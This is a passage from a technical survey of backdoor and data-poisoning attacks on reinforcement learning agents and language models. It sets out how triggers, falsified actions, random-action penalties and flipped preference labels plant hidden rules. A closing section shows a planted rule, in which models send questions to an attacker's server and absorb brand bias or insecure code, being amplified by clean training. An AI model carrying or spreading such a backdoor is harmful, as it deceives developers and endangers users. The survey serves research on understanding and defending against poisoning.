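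A simple task shows why clipping works. The agent can stop, which ends the episode with no reward, or go on and receive a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, going on is worth 9. An attacker wants the agent to stop when the trigger appears, but with clipping can report a reward of at most 1 for stopping and no less than 0 for going on, so the agent still goes on. Forcing the agent to stop a few times during training doesn't help the attacker either, because the agent learns from each forced stop that stopping is worth only 1.

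Q-Incept gets around the limit by editing the recorded action. The attacker finds a step where the agent chose "go on" and did well, adds the trigger to the recorded state and changes the recorded action to "stop". The record then shows the agent stopping and still collecting the later rewards. With a reported reward of 1 for the step itself, stopping appears to be worth 10 and going on 9. The environment still carries out the action the agent chose and only the record is false, whereas in Liu and Lai's attack the environment carries out a worse action.

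Rathbun and colleagues proved that, in an ideal version of this attack, the target action is at least as good as any other in every triggered state, and the best behaviour in ordinary states doesn't change. Other actions may tie with the target action in the ideal version, but the version they tested gives the target action the highest reward seen so far. The attacker also has to estimate which actions turned out well, so the practical attack only approximates the ideal one.

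The table shows attack success rates when all three attacks had to keep rewards within the normal range.

| Task | Triggered steps | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
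| Motorway merging | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

In the motorway task, SleeperNets' success rate fell from 100% to 1.5%, even though the attacker could now trigger twenty times as many steps. Extra poisoning sometimes made the older attacks less effective. In Frogger, for example, SleeperNets succeeded 46% of the time with 0.1% of steps triggered, but never with 0.3%. Q-Incept depended on false actions, and without them its success rate in the network task stayed below 5%.

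The motorway was also the hardest task for Q-Incept. Rathbun and colleagues suggest this is partly because all rewards there are positive, so the attacker can't punish disobedience. They also suggest that it matters that a crash ends the episode at once and that agents learn the task quickly. A designer might be able to use these features to protect an agent, although the attack still worked more often than not.

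Agents attacked with Q-Incept did their normal tasks well. In the four Atari games, they scored between 93% and 106% of the averages that Rathbun and colleagues later reported for unattacked agents.

### Punishing disobedience with random actions

Daze, the malicious simulator attack, needs no access to rewards. It adds a third kind of state, the dazed state, to the enlarged environment. In this state, the simulator replaces the agent's chosen actions with random ones.

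If the agent takes the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator doesn't carry it out and lets the agent continue as if the trigger had never appeared, so the agent loses nothing by taking that action. If the agent takes any other action, it enters a dazed state and loses control for several steps. During those steps, it receives the true rewards for acting at random.

Suppose the lamp lights up in state 3 of the chain. If the agent obeys, it keeps the state's usual value of 0.71. One random step would reduce this to 0.55, and eight in a row would reduce it to 0.07. The agent learns to choose "left", although it has never experienced what happens when it goes left while the lamp is on.

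#### The assumption behind the proof

Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state, it does better than choosing the next action at random:

$$V^\pi(s)>\mathbb E_{a'\sim\mathcal U(A)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a')\big],$$

where $\mathcal U(A)$ gives every action the same probability. They assume that the best policy for the victim's task is always reasonable. It follows that any policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator takes the target action in every triggered state and is also optimal for the true task.

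The assumption fails in a state where the agent's only choices are two equally long routes to the goal, because picking one at random does no harm. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work if the dazed agent may later reach a state where random actions do hurt. If random actions never hurt in a task, the agent would face no penalty for disobeying.

The results fit this reasoning. Single actions matter little in Breakout, which probably made it the easiest task for attacks that use rewards. But it was the hardest of the four games for Daze, since a harmless random action is a weak punishment. Against agents trained with deep Q-networks, Daze succeeded 96.5% of the time in Q\*bert but only 74.1% in Breakout.

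#### Results in simulation

The main tests used PPO, a common method for training neural network policies. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher are simulated robots, and Intersection and Waiter are driving and delivery tasks designed for real robots.

| Task | Triggered steps | Dazed steps | Attack success | Return without trigger | Normal agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
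| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

Daze interferes more than its poisoning rate suggests. In Half Cheetah, the trigger appeared on 1% of steps, but the attack affected 3%. The trigger for the first three tasks was artificial, an extra number added to the robot's readings, so these results don't show that an attacker could hide a trigger there.

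On those three tasks, SleeperNets succeeded at most 7.5% of the time and TrojDRL at most 65.5%. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both attacks to continuous actions, and they acknowledge that better adaptations may exist.

They also report that Daze preserved normal performance better than Q-Incept in all four games. However, the returns they list for Q-Incept match those the earlier paper reports for lower poisoning rates. With 0.3% of steps triggered, the earlier paper reports Q-Incept returns of 18,381 for Q\*bert, higher than Daze's, and 583 for Pacman, almost the same as Daze's.

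#### Results on robots

Rathbun and colleagues then put the trained policies on real robots, with a piece of foam hung in view of the depth camera as the trigger. In the crossing test, the robot normally waited for another robot to pass. With the foam in place, it began to stop, but drove on and crashed once the foam came into view. In a second test, a larger robot carried a ball on a plate to a table. It moved carefully without the trigger, but with the foam in view it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

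The simulated and real rooms were nearly the same size, and plain walls hid the background. The robots also relied on the camera alone, so an object placed in front of it could affect everything the policy received.

### Robots with several sensors

Many robots combine a camera with other sensors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a small wheeled robot that steers by a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The attacker can put a printed patch on the floor for the camera to see but can't control the LiDAR readings, which change as the robot moves. The policy therefore receives the same patch in many different observations, some unlike any in training.

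The policies were trained in simulation, with 5% of steps poisoned, and tested on the real robot. The study attacked two learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. BadRL, an earlier attack, concentrates on the states where the target action does most harm. DGBA, the study's own method, uses many varied patches during training instead of one and concentrates on the steps that influence learning most.

| Attack | PPO: reached the goal without trigger | PPO: attack success | TRPO: reached the goal without trigger | TRPO: attack success |
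|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets, which had succeeded every time in its own simulated tests, did worst on the robot. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results of the older attacks mainly to the sensors the attacker can't control. Their experiments didn't include a camera-only robot for comparison, so they don't isolate this cause. Differences between simulated and real images may explain part of the drop. When Huang and colleagues stopped varying the patch's size, brightness and similar features during training, DGBA's success against PPO fell from 83.5% to 56.7%.

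DGBA also has an advantage over the older attacks because its attacker trains the victim's network directly to produce the target action, which requires more access than changing observations and rewards. Even so, success fell to 43.4% when the attacker used a single fixed patch. This drop is stronger evidence that a fixed trigger is unreliable on such a robot, whatever the exact cause, than the comparison with older attacks.

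Poisoning more steps made the attack only slightly more successful and made normal driving worse. With 15% of steps poisoned, DGBA succeeded 89.4% of the time, but the robot reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the trigger.

### Is normal performance evidence of stealth?

All of these studies treat an attack as stealthy if the agent performs normally without the trigger. But normal performance gives the victim almost no evidence about whether a backdoor exists. On the chain, an agent with a perfect backdoor goes right in every state while the lamp is off and earns exactly what an untouched agent earns, so the victim can't distinguish the two by testing with the lamp off, however often they repeat the test.

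Normal performance is also weak evidence that an attack would go unnoticed, because a victim can check more than the final score. In Q\*bert, a victim who checked for out-of-range rewards would detect SleeperNets however well the agent played. Q-Incept would pass that check, but a victim who kept a separate log of the agent's actions could find that they differed from the stored actions.

Daze leaves the rewards unchanged but adds strange images and random actions to training. Rathbun and colleagues argue that these could pass for domain randomisation, the variation that engineers deliberately add to simulators so that robots can work in the real world. This is plausible, but they did not test whether engineers would be fooled.

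Many algorithms that learn from stored data avoid actions and situations unlike those in the data, so a conspicuous trigger may fail as well as attract attention. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger in which every sensor reading is within its usual range but the combination is rare. Checking each reading separately would reveal nothing wrong, though checking how the readings vary together might. However, the more ordinary a trigger looks, the more likely it is to occur by accident and make the agent fail in normal use. The proofs for SleeperNets and Daze rule this out by assuming that triggered states never occur naturally.

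Average scores can also hide damage. Unattacked agents in Pacman averaged 629 points with a standard deviation of 236, so a victim whose agent scored 100 points below that average would have little reason to suspect an attack. Researchers can compare the victim's agent with agents they trained without interference, but a customer who has only the malicious simulator can't train a clean agent for comparison.

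## When does an attack stop, and does the rule outlast it?

In an attack on a learning agent, "termination" can mean the end of an episode, a phase of the attack, or training. When an episode ends, the environment resets but the agent keeps what it has learned. A phase of the attack ends when the attacker changes tactics or gives up, and the test for when to do this is called the stopping condition. Training ends when engineers stop updating the policy and put it to use.

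The Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues stops targeting a state once the target action has the highest Q-value there. In *TooBadRL*, the attacker starts only once a statistical test shows that training on the normal task has levelled off. In experiments with fixed delays, agents attacked from the start learned the backdoor quickly but did their normal task badly throughout. In most tasks, backdoor and normal-task performance both came close to their best values only when the attacker had waited for 40 to 50% of training.

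### Exploring with coin flips

U2, the 2021 attack by Rakhsha and colleagues on unknown learners in an unknown environment, has a stopping condition backed by a proof. This condition determines when the attacker stops using learners to explore and starts misleading them.

While exploring, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen with equal probability. No action is then better than any other, but a learner can find that out only by trying each one many times. The proof compares this environment with two near-copies, one in which a particular action gives slightly more reward on average and one in which it gives slightly less. A learner that had hardly tried the action would see almost the same rewards in both and choose the same policy, which would be wrong in one of them. A learner that reliably finds good policies must therefore try every action often, and the attacker records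 the true rewards and transitions each time.

These records narrow down what the environment could be. If the attacker has seen an action $N$ times in some state, its true average reward probably lies within $u/\sqrt N$ of the observed average, and its transition probabilities have a similar range of size $w/\sqrt N$. The numbers $u$ and $w$ depend on the noise, the size of the task and the number of learners. The attacker then looks for penalties on wrong actions that would teach the target policy in every environment consistent with these ranges.

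The remaining uncertainty makes these penalties larger than necessary. The attacker wants each one to exceed the penalty a fully informed attacker would use by at most $m$, a number chosen in advance. They can't check this directly without knowing the environment, so they stop exploring when a stricter condition holds for every state and non-target action:

$$2\hat e_Q+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}+e_\mu}\le m,\qquad \hat e_Q=\frac{2u+2\gamma \hat R\,w}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N_{\min}}}.$$

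Here $\hat e_Q$ bounds the error in the Q-values, $\hat R$ is the estimated range of the rewards, and $N_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-tried state-action pair. The other two terms cover uncertainty about how often the agent would incur a penalty. $\mu_{\text{low}}$ is the lowest plausible share of time in the state, $e_\mu$ is its possible error, and $\varepsilon$ is the required margin.

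The condition is very conservative. One example is the chain of five states, with episodes starting equally often in each of the four states before the goal, 1,000 learners, a noise level of 1 and a 5% chance that the ranges miss the truth. For $m=1$, the first term alone requires more than 16 million observations of every pair. An attacker could switch earlier and might well succeed, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

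#### Stopping early or late

An attacker who stops exploring early has to use penalties large enough to cover every environment that is still possible. Stopping later means using coin flips for longer, and the learners aren't learning the target policy during that time. Halving $m$ requires about four times as many observations, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number.

Suppose that exploring to $m=1$ takes 10 learners and exploring to $m=0.5$ takes 40. Each exploring learner costs the attacker about 1.1 per step: 0.6 for changed rewards and 0.5 for steps off target. The misled learners depart from the target policy on 1% of steps, so the smaller $m$ lowers the average cost by at most 0.005 per step. With 1,000 learners, the 30 extra explorers add 0.033 to the average cost per step, so the attacker should stop at $m=1$. With 100,000 learners they add only 0.0003, so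 the attacker should continue to $m=0.5$.

Rakhsha and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the average cost is at most

$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,C+\big(\|\Delta^*\|_\infty+\lambda+m\big)\,\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T)}{T}.$$

At most $k_0$ of the $L$ learners explore, each at a cost of up to $C$ per step. $\|\Delta^*\|_\infty$ is the fully informed attacker's largest penalty, $\lambda$ is the cost of an off-target step, and $\text{SubOpt}(T)$ bounds the number of clearly inferior actions a learner takes in $T$ steps. Since $k_0$ grows only with the logarithm of $L$, the cost approaches zero as the number of learners and their training time grow.

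This theorem, rather than an experiment, supports U2, and it applies only to learners that are good enough at finding near-best policies. U2 also has no rule for abandoning the attack. If the learners explored too little to meet the theorem's condition, the attacker would keep giving coin-flip rewards until no learners were left.

### An attack that can give up

The black-box attack that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues published in 2026 works on a single learner and does have such a rule. It applies to linear environments whose features the attacker knows. The attacker chooses a set of states to work with and returns the verdict "non-attackable" if any of these checks fails:

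1. **Before interfering**, the attacker checks whether any linear rule of limited size scores the target action above the alternatives in all the chosen states. This requires only the features.
2. **During stage 1**, the attacker uses false rewards to steer the learner towards the target policy, while estimating how each action affects later value. The data must confirm within $T_1$ episodes that the target policy looks best.
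3. **Before stage 2**, the attacker uses the record of the learner following the target policy to estimate its true Q-values. There must be penalties that outweigh every alternative's possible advantage and leave rewards for target actions unchanged.

If all three succeed, the attacker penalises other actions for the rest of training and makes small corrections to the rewards for target actions to offset the false rewards from stage 1.

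The length of stage 1 involves the same trade-off as in U2. If stage 1 lasts $T_1$ of the $T$ episodes, the total cost grows like $\sqrt{T\,T_1}+T/\sqrt{T_1}$, ignoring constants and a smaller term. With 10,000 episodes, this gives 2,000 if stage 1 lasts 100 episodes, but 2,500 if it lasts 25 or 400. The best length is about $\sqrt T$ episodes, which makes the total grow like $T^{3/4}$.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that the verdict "non-attackable" means only that this procedure could not certify an attack on the chosen states with the available data. An attack might still work on another set of states, or with false rewards that change over time. The third check is especially sensitive to a lack of data, because the attacker has to assume that each alternative has the largest advantage the data allow. With few observations, the necessary penalties may exceed the size limit even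 when the true advantages are small. A defender who ran the procedure for too short a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the environment is robust. The researchers' separate theorem on attackability gives a firmer answer but requires full knowledge of the environment.

### Attacks with no stopping point

Most attacks in the literature never stop. After the Fast Adaptive Attack has captured its last target state, the attacker stays and corrects any reward that would undo the result. The attack phase of U2 continues until the last learner has finished.

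Theorists judge an attack's success by whether the average amount of tampering per step approaches zero. An attacker can meet this standard without ever stopping, and the standard doesn't require the agent to keep following the rule after the attack ends.

Other studies fix the length of training in advance. Xu and colleagues exploit a weakness they describe in deep reinforcement learning, where a learner under attack may not sample the environment enough and may wrongly settle on a worse policy by the end of training. If engineers then freeze the policy, the attacker has no reason to continue the deception.

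#### What a finite run can show

A fixed-length experiment can show that an attack taught a particular learner the misleading rule within that time, and how long it took. If real training would last equally long, this result is what matters. But the experiment can't show that the attacker's average interference would eventually fall to zero.

Suppose one attack has a total cost of $10\sqrt t$ after $t$ episodes and another has a total cost of $5\sqrt t+0.035t$. After 20,000 episodes, the length of the runs by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the totals are 1,414 and 1,407. Both curves become less steep over time, so both attacks would pass their straight-line test. After two million episodes, the totals are 14,142 and 77,071. As the number of episodes grows, the first attack's average cost per episode approaches zero, while the second's approaches 0.035.

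Short runs can also make temporary damage look lasting. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked deep Q-networks that had almost finished learning Breakout or Pong. When the attacker altered 20% or 40% of the images, the agents' scores fell steadily to a minimum and then recovered, even though the attack continued. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent can adapt only once its stored experience contains enough altered images. At 80% and 100%, the agents failed to recover "in the span of our experiments", so they might have recovered in a longer run.

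### After the attacker leaves

Whether a rule survives the attack depends on whether the agent keeps learning and on what it then experiences. Take the attack on the chain with a cap of 0.2, which leaves the agent with Q-values of 0.352 for "left" and 0.280 for "right" at the wall. The attacker leaves and the rewards are true again. The agent goes left, bumps into the wall and receives −0.1. With a learning rate of 0.9, the value of "left" becomes

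$$0.1\times0.352+0.9\times(-0.1+0.9\times0.352)=0.230,$$

which is below 0.280. One clean update has restored "right" as the preferred action. With a learning rate of 0.1, each bump lowers the value more slowly, to 0.338, 0.325, 0.312, 0.299, 0.286 and finally 0.273, so recovery takes six updates.

A rule taught by penalties can last much longer. That attacker never changes the reward for bumping into the wall, so the agent's value for "left", −1, is already correct for an agent that stays at the wall. After the attack stops, another bump gives $-0.1+0.9\times(-1)=-1$, which leaves that value unchanged. The agent's mistake is to value "right" at slightly less than −1, and it can correct this only by stepping right.

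| Agent when the attack ends | What restores "right" at the wall |
|---|---|
| Capped attack, learning rate 0.9 | 1 bump |
| Capped attack, learning rate 0.1 | 6 bumps |
| Capped attack, learning rate 0.01 | 55 bumps |
| Penalty attack, exploration rate 0.1 | The first step right, after about 20 steps at the wall on average |
| Penalty attack, no exploration | Nothing |
| Any attack, frozen policy | Nothing |

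A frozen policy never recovers because the agent no longer updates its values. An agent that learns but doesn't explore may also keep the rule forever, even though every reward it receives is true. So in this case, the attack that takes the least effort to maintain against an agent that is still learning also leaves the rule that lasts longer.

Recovery also requires the agent to visit the wall. If every episode starts next to the goal, the rule lasts for the roughly 8,000 steps the agent needs to reach the wall by exploring. Deep Q-networks add another delay because they learn from stored experience and may reuse false rewards long after the attack ends.

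Wang and colleagues point out a similar effect in agents that learn from a model's predictions. The finished policy may no longer use the model but can retain biases learned from it. Agents that can adapt after deployment can recover quickly. In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents in a simulated grid world regained good performance within two episodes by using shared knowledge of the environment.

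An attack can also have a brief after-effect without teaching a rule. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests agents that keep a memory of what they have seen. False images in the first half of an episode generally did more damage than the same number in the second half, partly because errors in the memory still affected decisions after the images were accurate again. Clearing the memory would remove this effect but not a learned rule.

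### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Clean training can't correct a backdoor in a table of Q-values if the lamp on the chain stays off, because the agent never updates its entries for "lamp on". A neural network has no separate entries, so training without the trigger can weaken the backdoor or leave it intact.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how well backdoors persist in language models that work as programming agents. The models first learned to imitate examples of successful work, then trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with no trigger in either stage.

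| Model | Attack success at the start | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Imitation training removed most of the backdoor, but the reinforcement learning that followed did not reduce it further. The rise from 7% to 8% is a single case, because each figure comes from 100 tests. The reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps, and longer or different training might have done more. Zhan and colleagues also gave the smaller model more imitation training on the same examples, and this reduced the backdoor further but did not eliminate it.

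Methods that help a model keep its old skills can also preserve a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), training a small language model on new tasks lowered its accuracy on the original task and reduced attack success to 67%. When the training also included clean examples from the original task, accuracy recovered and attack success returned to 100%.

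Ma and colleagues studied 14,664 combinations of backdoor attacks and techniques that keep a network able to learn, in agents that play games or control robots. The techniques had little effect on attack success when the attacker added the backdoor during the original training, but most of them weakened the backdoor when the attacker added it to an already trained agent.

The exception was sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards parameters that can change slightly without affecting the network's error much. On robot tasks, it raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 32.6%. Combining it with other techniques raised the rate to as much as 41.8% and also improved normal performance. A backdoor that tolerates small parameter changes might survive later training better, but Ma and colleagues didn't test this, because they applied the techniques while the attacker was inserting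 the backdoor, not in clean training afterwards.

### When episodes end early

An attack that makes episodes end sooner leaves fewer steps on which to record harm. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, found this with a simulated drone that has to stay within a boundary. They falsified the observations of a policy that had already been trained, so the drone learned nothing from the attack. The same problem affects tests of learned rules.

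Each step outside the boundary added a cost of 1, and an episode lasted up to 300 steps. As the attacker made larger changes to the observations, the average cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost per episode rose from 27 to 55, then fell. Because the total also depends on episode length, an episode of fewer than 103 steps at the highest cost per step would have a lower total than under the weakest attack. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost per step and the share of early endings along with the total.

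In tests on a real robot, every step remaining in a run after the robot left the track counted as a violation, so a crash could not improve the score. The attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, usually within about the first 100 of 300 steps, and the violation rate averaged 65%. Most of that rate reflects when the robot left the track rather than how it drove before that.

Ending an episode early can make an agent look better or worse than it is, depending on the rewards. In the chain, an agent that walks into the wall forever has a return of −1. If a time limit ended the episode after five steps, the same agent would score −0.41 and seem less than half as badly misled. In a game that gives points for surviving, an early ending lowers the score, so an agent that makes one fatal mistake can look as if it played badly throughout.

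## Does this happen to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Attackers can mislead language models by altering the feedback used in training. In one 2026 study, accurate rewards alone strengthened a rule that an attacker had planted earlier. The causes are the same as in the chain of five states, but several of the theorems' assumptions don't hold for language models.

### The text so far is the state

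A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, including the prompt and any tool results. The action is the next token or, in a coarser description, the next complete answer or tool call.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B* (2026) describes tool-using agents in this way, but replaces the discounted sum of rewards with a single reward at the end. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a reward only at the end of an episode. That reward is a weighted sum of scores for criteria such as completing the task and following a style. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, distinguishes such multi-step training from classical training, in which an episode usually ends after one answer.

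The reward can come from people who compare answers, from a reward model trained to imitate their preferences, or from an automatic checker that compares an answer with a known solution.

#### What carries over from the theory

The definitions of a policy, a target policy and a misleading rule still apply to language models, as does the idea of a Q-value. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that a language model's token probabilities always correspond to the best Q-values for some reward function, if the best policy is allowed some randomness. That reward function may not be the one the developers intended, so we can't tell from the probabilities alone whether a rule is misleading.

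Guarantees that require the agent to visit every state don't apply to language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the model is trained on almost none of them. What it learns from one prompt also changes its answers to others.

In the chain, changing every reward by $\Delta$ could move a Q-value by $10\Delta$, but with a single reward at the end, the Q-value can move by at most $\Delta$. The attacker therefore can't make an answer look best if its true expected reward is more than $2\Delta$ below the best answer's. This limit doesn't protect a model whose checker gives 0 or 1 if the attacker can reverse the verdict.

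Developers also usually penalise a model for moving far from a reference policy, the model they started with. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) reuses epsilon-robust optimality for a learner without this penalty. With the penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over several answers, so the paper requires only that the learned policy be close to the target.

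### Changing which answer people preferred

Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and eight prefer A. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. If the reference policy favours neither answer, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(\frac{\text{votes for A}}{\text{votes for B}}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

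where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference policy. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are about a million to one in favour of A. If an attacker reverses four of the eight votes for A, B wins by six to four and the model gives B 98% of the time.

Real datasets contain comparisons of many answers, and each label affects the others. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses this case for log-linear policies, in which a fixed list of features describes each answer and training adjusts only their weights. Reversing a label then shifts the training gradient by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the true label, that label pushes the model one way with strength $1-p$, and the reversed label pushes it the opposite way with strength $p$. The two strengths add up to 1, so the shift is always $\beta$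 times the difference between the answers' features.

The attacker therefore has to choose labels whose shifts add up to the right total:

$$\text{minimise the number of ones in } x\quad\text{so that}\quad \|Vx+g^\dagger\|\le\varepsilon.$$

Each entry of $x$ is 1 if the label is reversed and 0 otherwise, and each column of $V$ is the change in the gradient from reversing one label. The vector $g^\dagger$ is the gradient on the clean data at the target policy. If the changes from the reversed labels cancel $g^\dagger$, training settles at the target policy.

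Reversing one label shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$ reversals. An attack with $K$ reversals also fails if $\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt K$ times the largest factor by which $V$ can stretch a vector. This factor is small when the shifts are weak and point in different directions.

In a test on 50 real comparisons, two search methods found the same seven labels to reverse. The retrained policy was about 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the cleanly trained policy. The researchers had derived the target from seven labels they chose first, so the test shows that an attacker can find a solution when one exists, but not that one exists for most target policies. For models that aren't log-linear, the shift generally depends on what the model has already learned.

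#### Tests on full language models

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calculates the fewest label changes that would produce the same reward model as a given attack. When there are many more comparisons than features, different sets of changes have the same effect, so the attacker can pick the smallest set.

The experiments started from an attack that reversed 5% of the labels to make models write longer answers. On 160,800 comparisons, the proposed method needed 20 to 30% fewer reversals, but it also had a smaller effect. One model's answers became 27% longer, compared with 55% under the original attack. On a much smaller dataset, with fewer training comparisons than the models had features, the method didn't reduce the number of reversals needed. The theory assumes fixed features, whereas these experiments trained the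 whole model.

Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds new comparisons to a clean dataset. They give upper limits on how many additions are enough, and these limits grow with the size of the clean dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes this as the number an attacker needs, but fewer additions might also be enough. Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to training with a reward model, as the attacker's target policy moves further from the reference policy.

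#### Misleading the reward model is easier

In an early study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that a misled reward model doesn't always mislead the language model trained with it. They mislabelled some comparisons so that a trigger would make the language model give harmful answers. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model picked the safer answer in only 44% of triggered comparisons, down from 75%. But the language model learned the backdoor only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, or 3% with a second round of training.

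Automatic checkers don't remove the risk of backdoors. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can plant one by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, without touching the checker.

### A planted rule that clean training strengthened

In the work described so far, the attacker altered data that determined the reward or that the model saw during reinforcement learning. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), the attacker acts earlier, when the model learns by imitating examples, and teaches it to send questions to a server the attacker controls and use the replies. The attacker does not change the reinforcement learning data, the rewards or the training program.

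The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in 0 to 0.2% of answers. Afterwards, they contacted it in 40 to 98% of answers to questions like those in training, and in 13 to 30% of answers to held-out questions from other datasets.

The increase was sudden. Qwen3-8B made no server calls for 144 training steps, but by step 300 it contacted the server in nearly every training answer. In three repeat runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose every time but reached only 40 to 65%. In another test, a model with less initial poisoning never developed the behaviour.

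How much poisoning is necessary remains unclear. Lai and colleagues say that 2% of the data was poisoned in that unsuccessful test, but elsewhere they say that less than 1% of their data was poisoned.

#### Why the reward reinforced it

The server returned correct answers, so contacting it earned more reward than working alone. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage is

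$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

Suppose a model gives four answers to a hard question and only the one that used the server is right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training then makes the server call more likely and the unaided attempts less likely. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would be zero. Training therefore reinforces the behaviour on questions the model can't reliably solve.

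Qwen3-8B's accuracy on training questions rose from 44% to 97% as the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%. Lai and colleagues also report that server calls gained a higher advantage from about step 80, before they became common. This conflicts with the report of no calls until step 144, because a call must occur to have an advantage. The early rate was probably very low rather than zero. A more direct test would be to make the server return wrong answers and see whether the behaviour disappears.

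In their earlier study of programming agents, Zhan and colleagues found that clean reinforcement learning left backdoors almost unchanged. The triggers never appeared during that training, so the rewards had no triggered behaviour to reinforce. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to amplify a planted behaviour only if it receives more reward than the alternatives, and to suppress it if it receives less.

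#### Biases that remained without the server

The attacker can also add other material to the server's correct answers. If the model copies that material into its own answer, training reinforces the whole answer, including the copied part, which did not contribute to the reward.

Lai and colleagues used this to change which brand Qwen3-8B recommended. On 103 held-out questions about 3D printers, mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of Creality, which the model had preferred, fell from 64% to 21%.

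They then taught models to write code with a security flaw and tested them on 300 held-out programming prompts. They counted only answers written without contacting the server, so the flaw had to come from the model itself. In Qwen3-8B, the share of insecure answers rose from 6% to 72% with the heaviest poisoning, and ended at 26% and 52% with lighter poisoning. It stayed at 2% in a model without the planted rule. In a second open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

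Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to contact the server but refused to copy the brand recommendations, so that attack failed. The tests show that a bias can remain when a model doesn't use the server, but they don't show how long the bias would last under further training.

#### An attacker who never touches the rewards

In the decision process, this attacker controls what happens after one action, contacting the server. The rewards accurately reflect whether the answer is right but ignore how the model obtained it, so contacting the server is the better action under those rewards. This behaviour is misleading only because the developers also want the model to keep questions private and solve them itself. The attack therefore combines poisoning with a reward that leaves out part of the true task.

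A safety test before reinforcement learning can miss a rare behaviour that training then makes more common. A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of answers has a 61% chance of not appearing in a test of 500 questions. Qwen3-8B generated 64 answers at each training step, so the same behaviour would appear about six times in the first 100 steps, and each rewarded use could make it more common.

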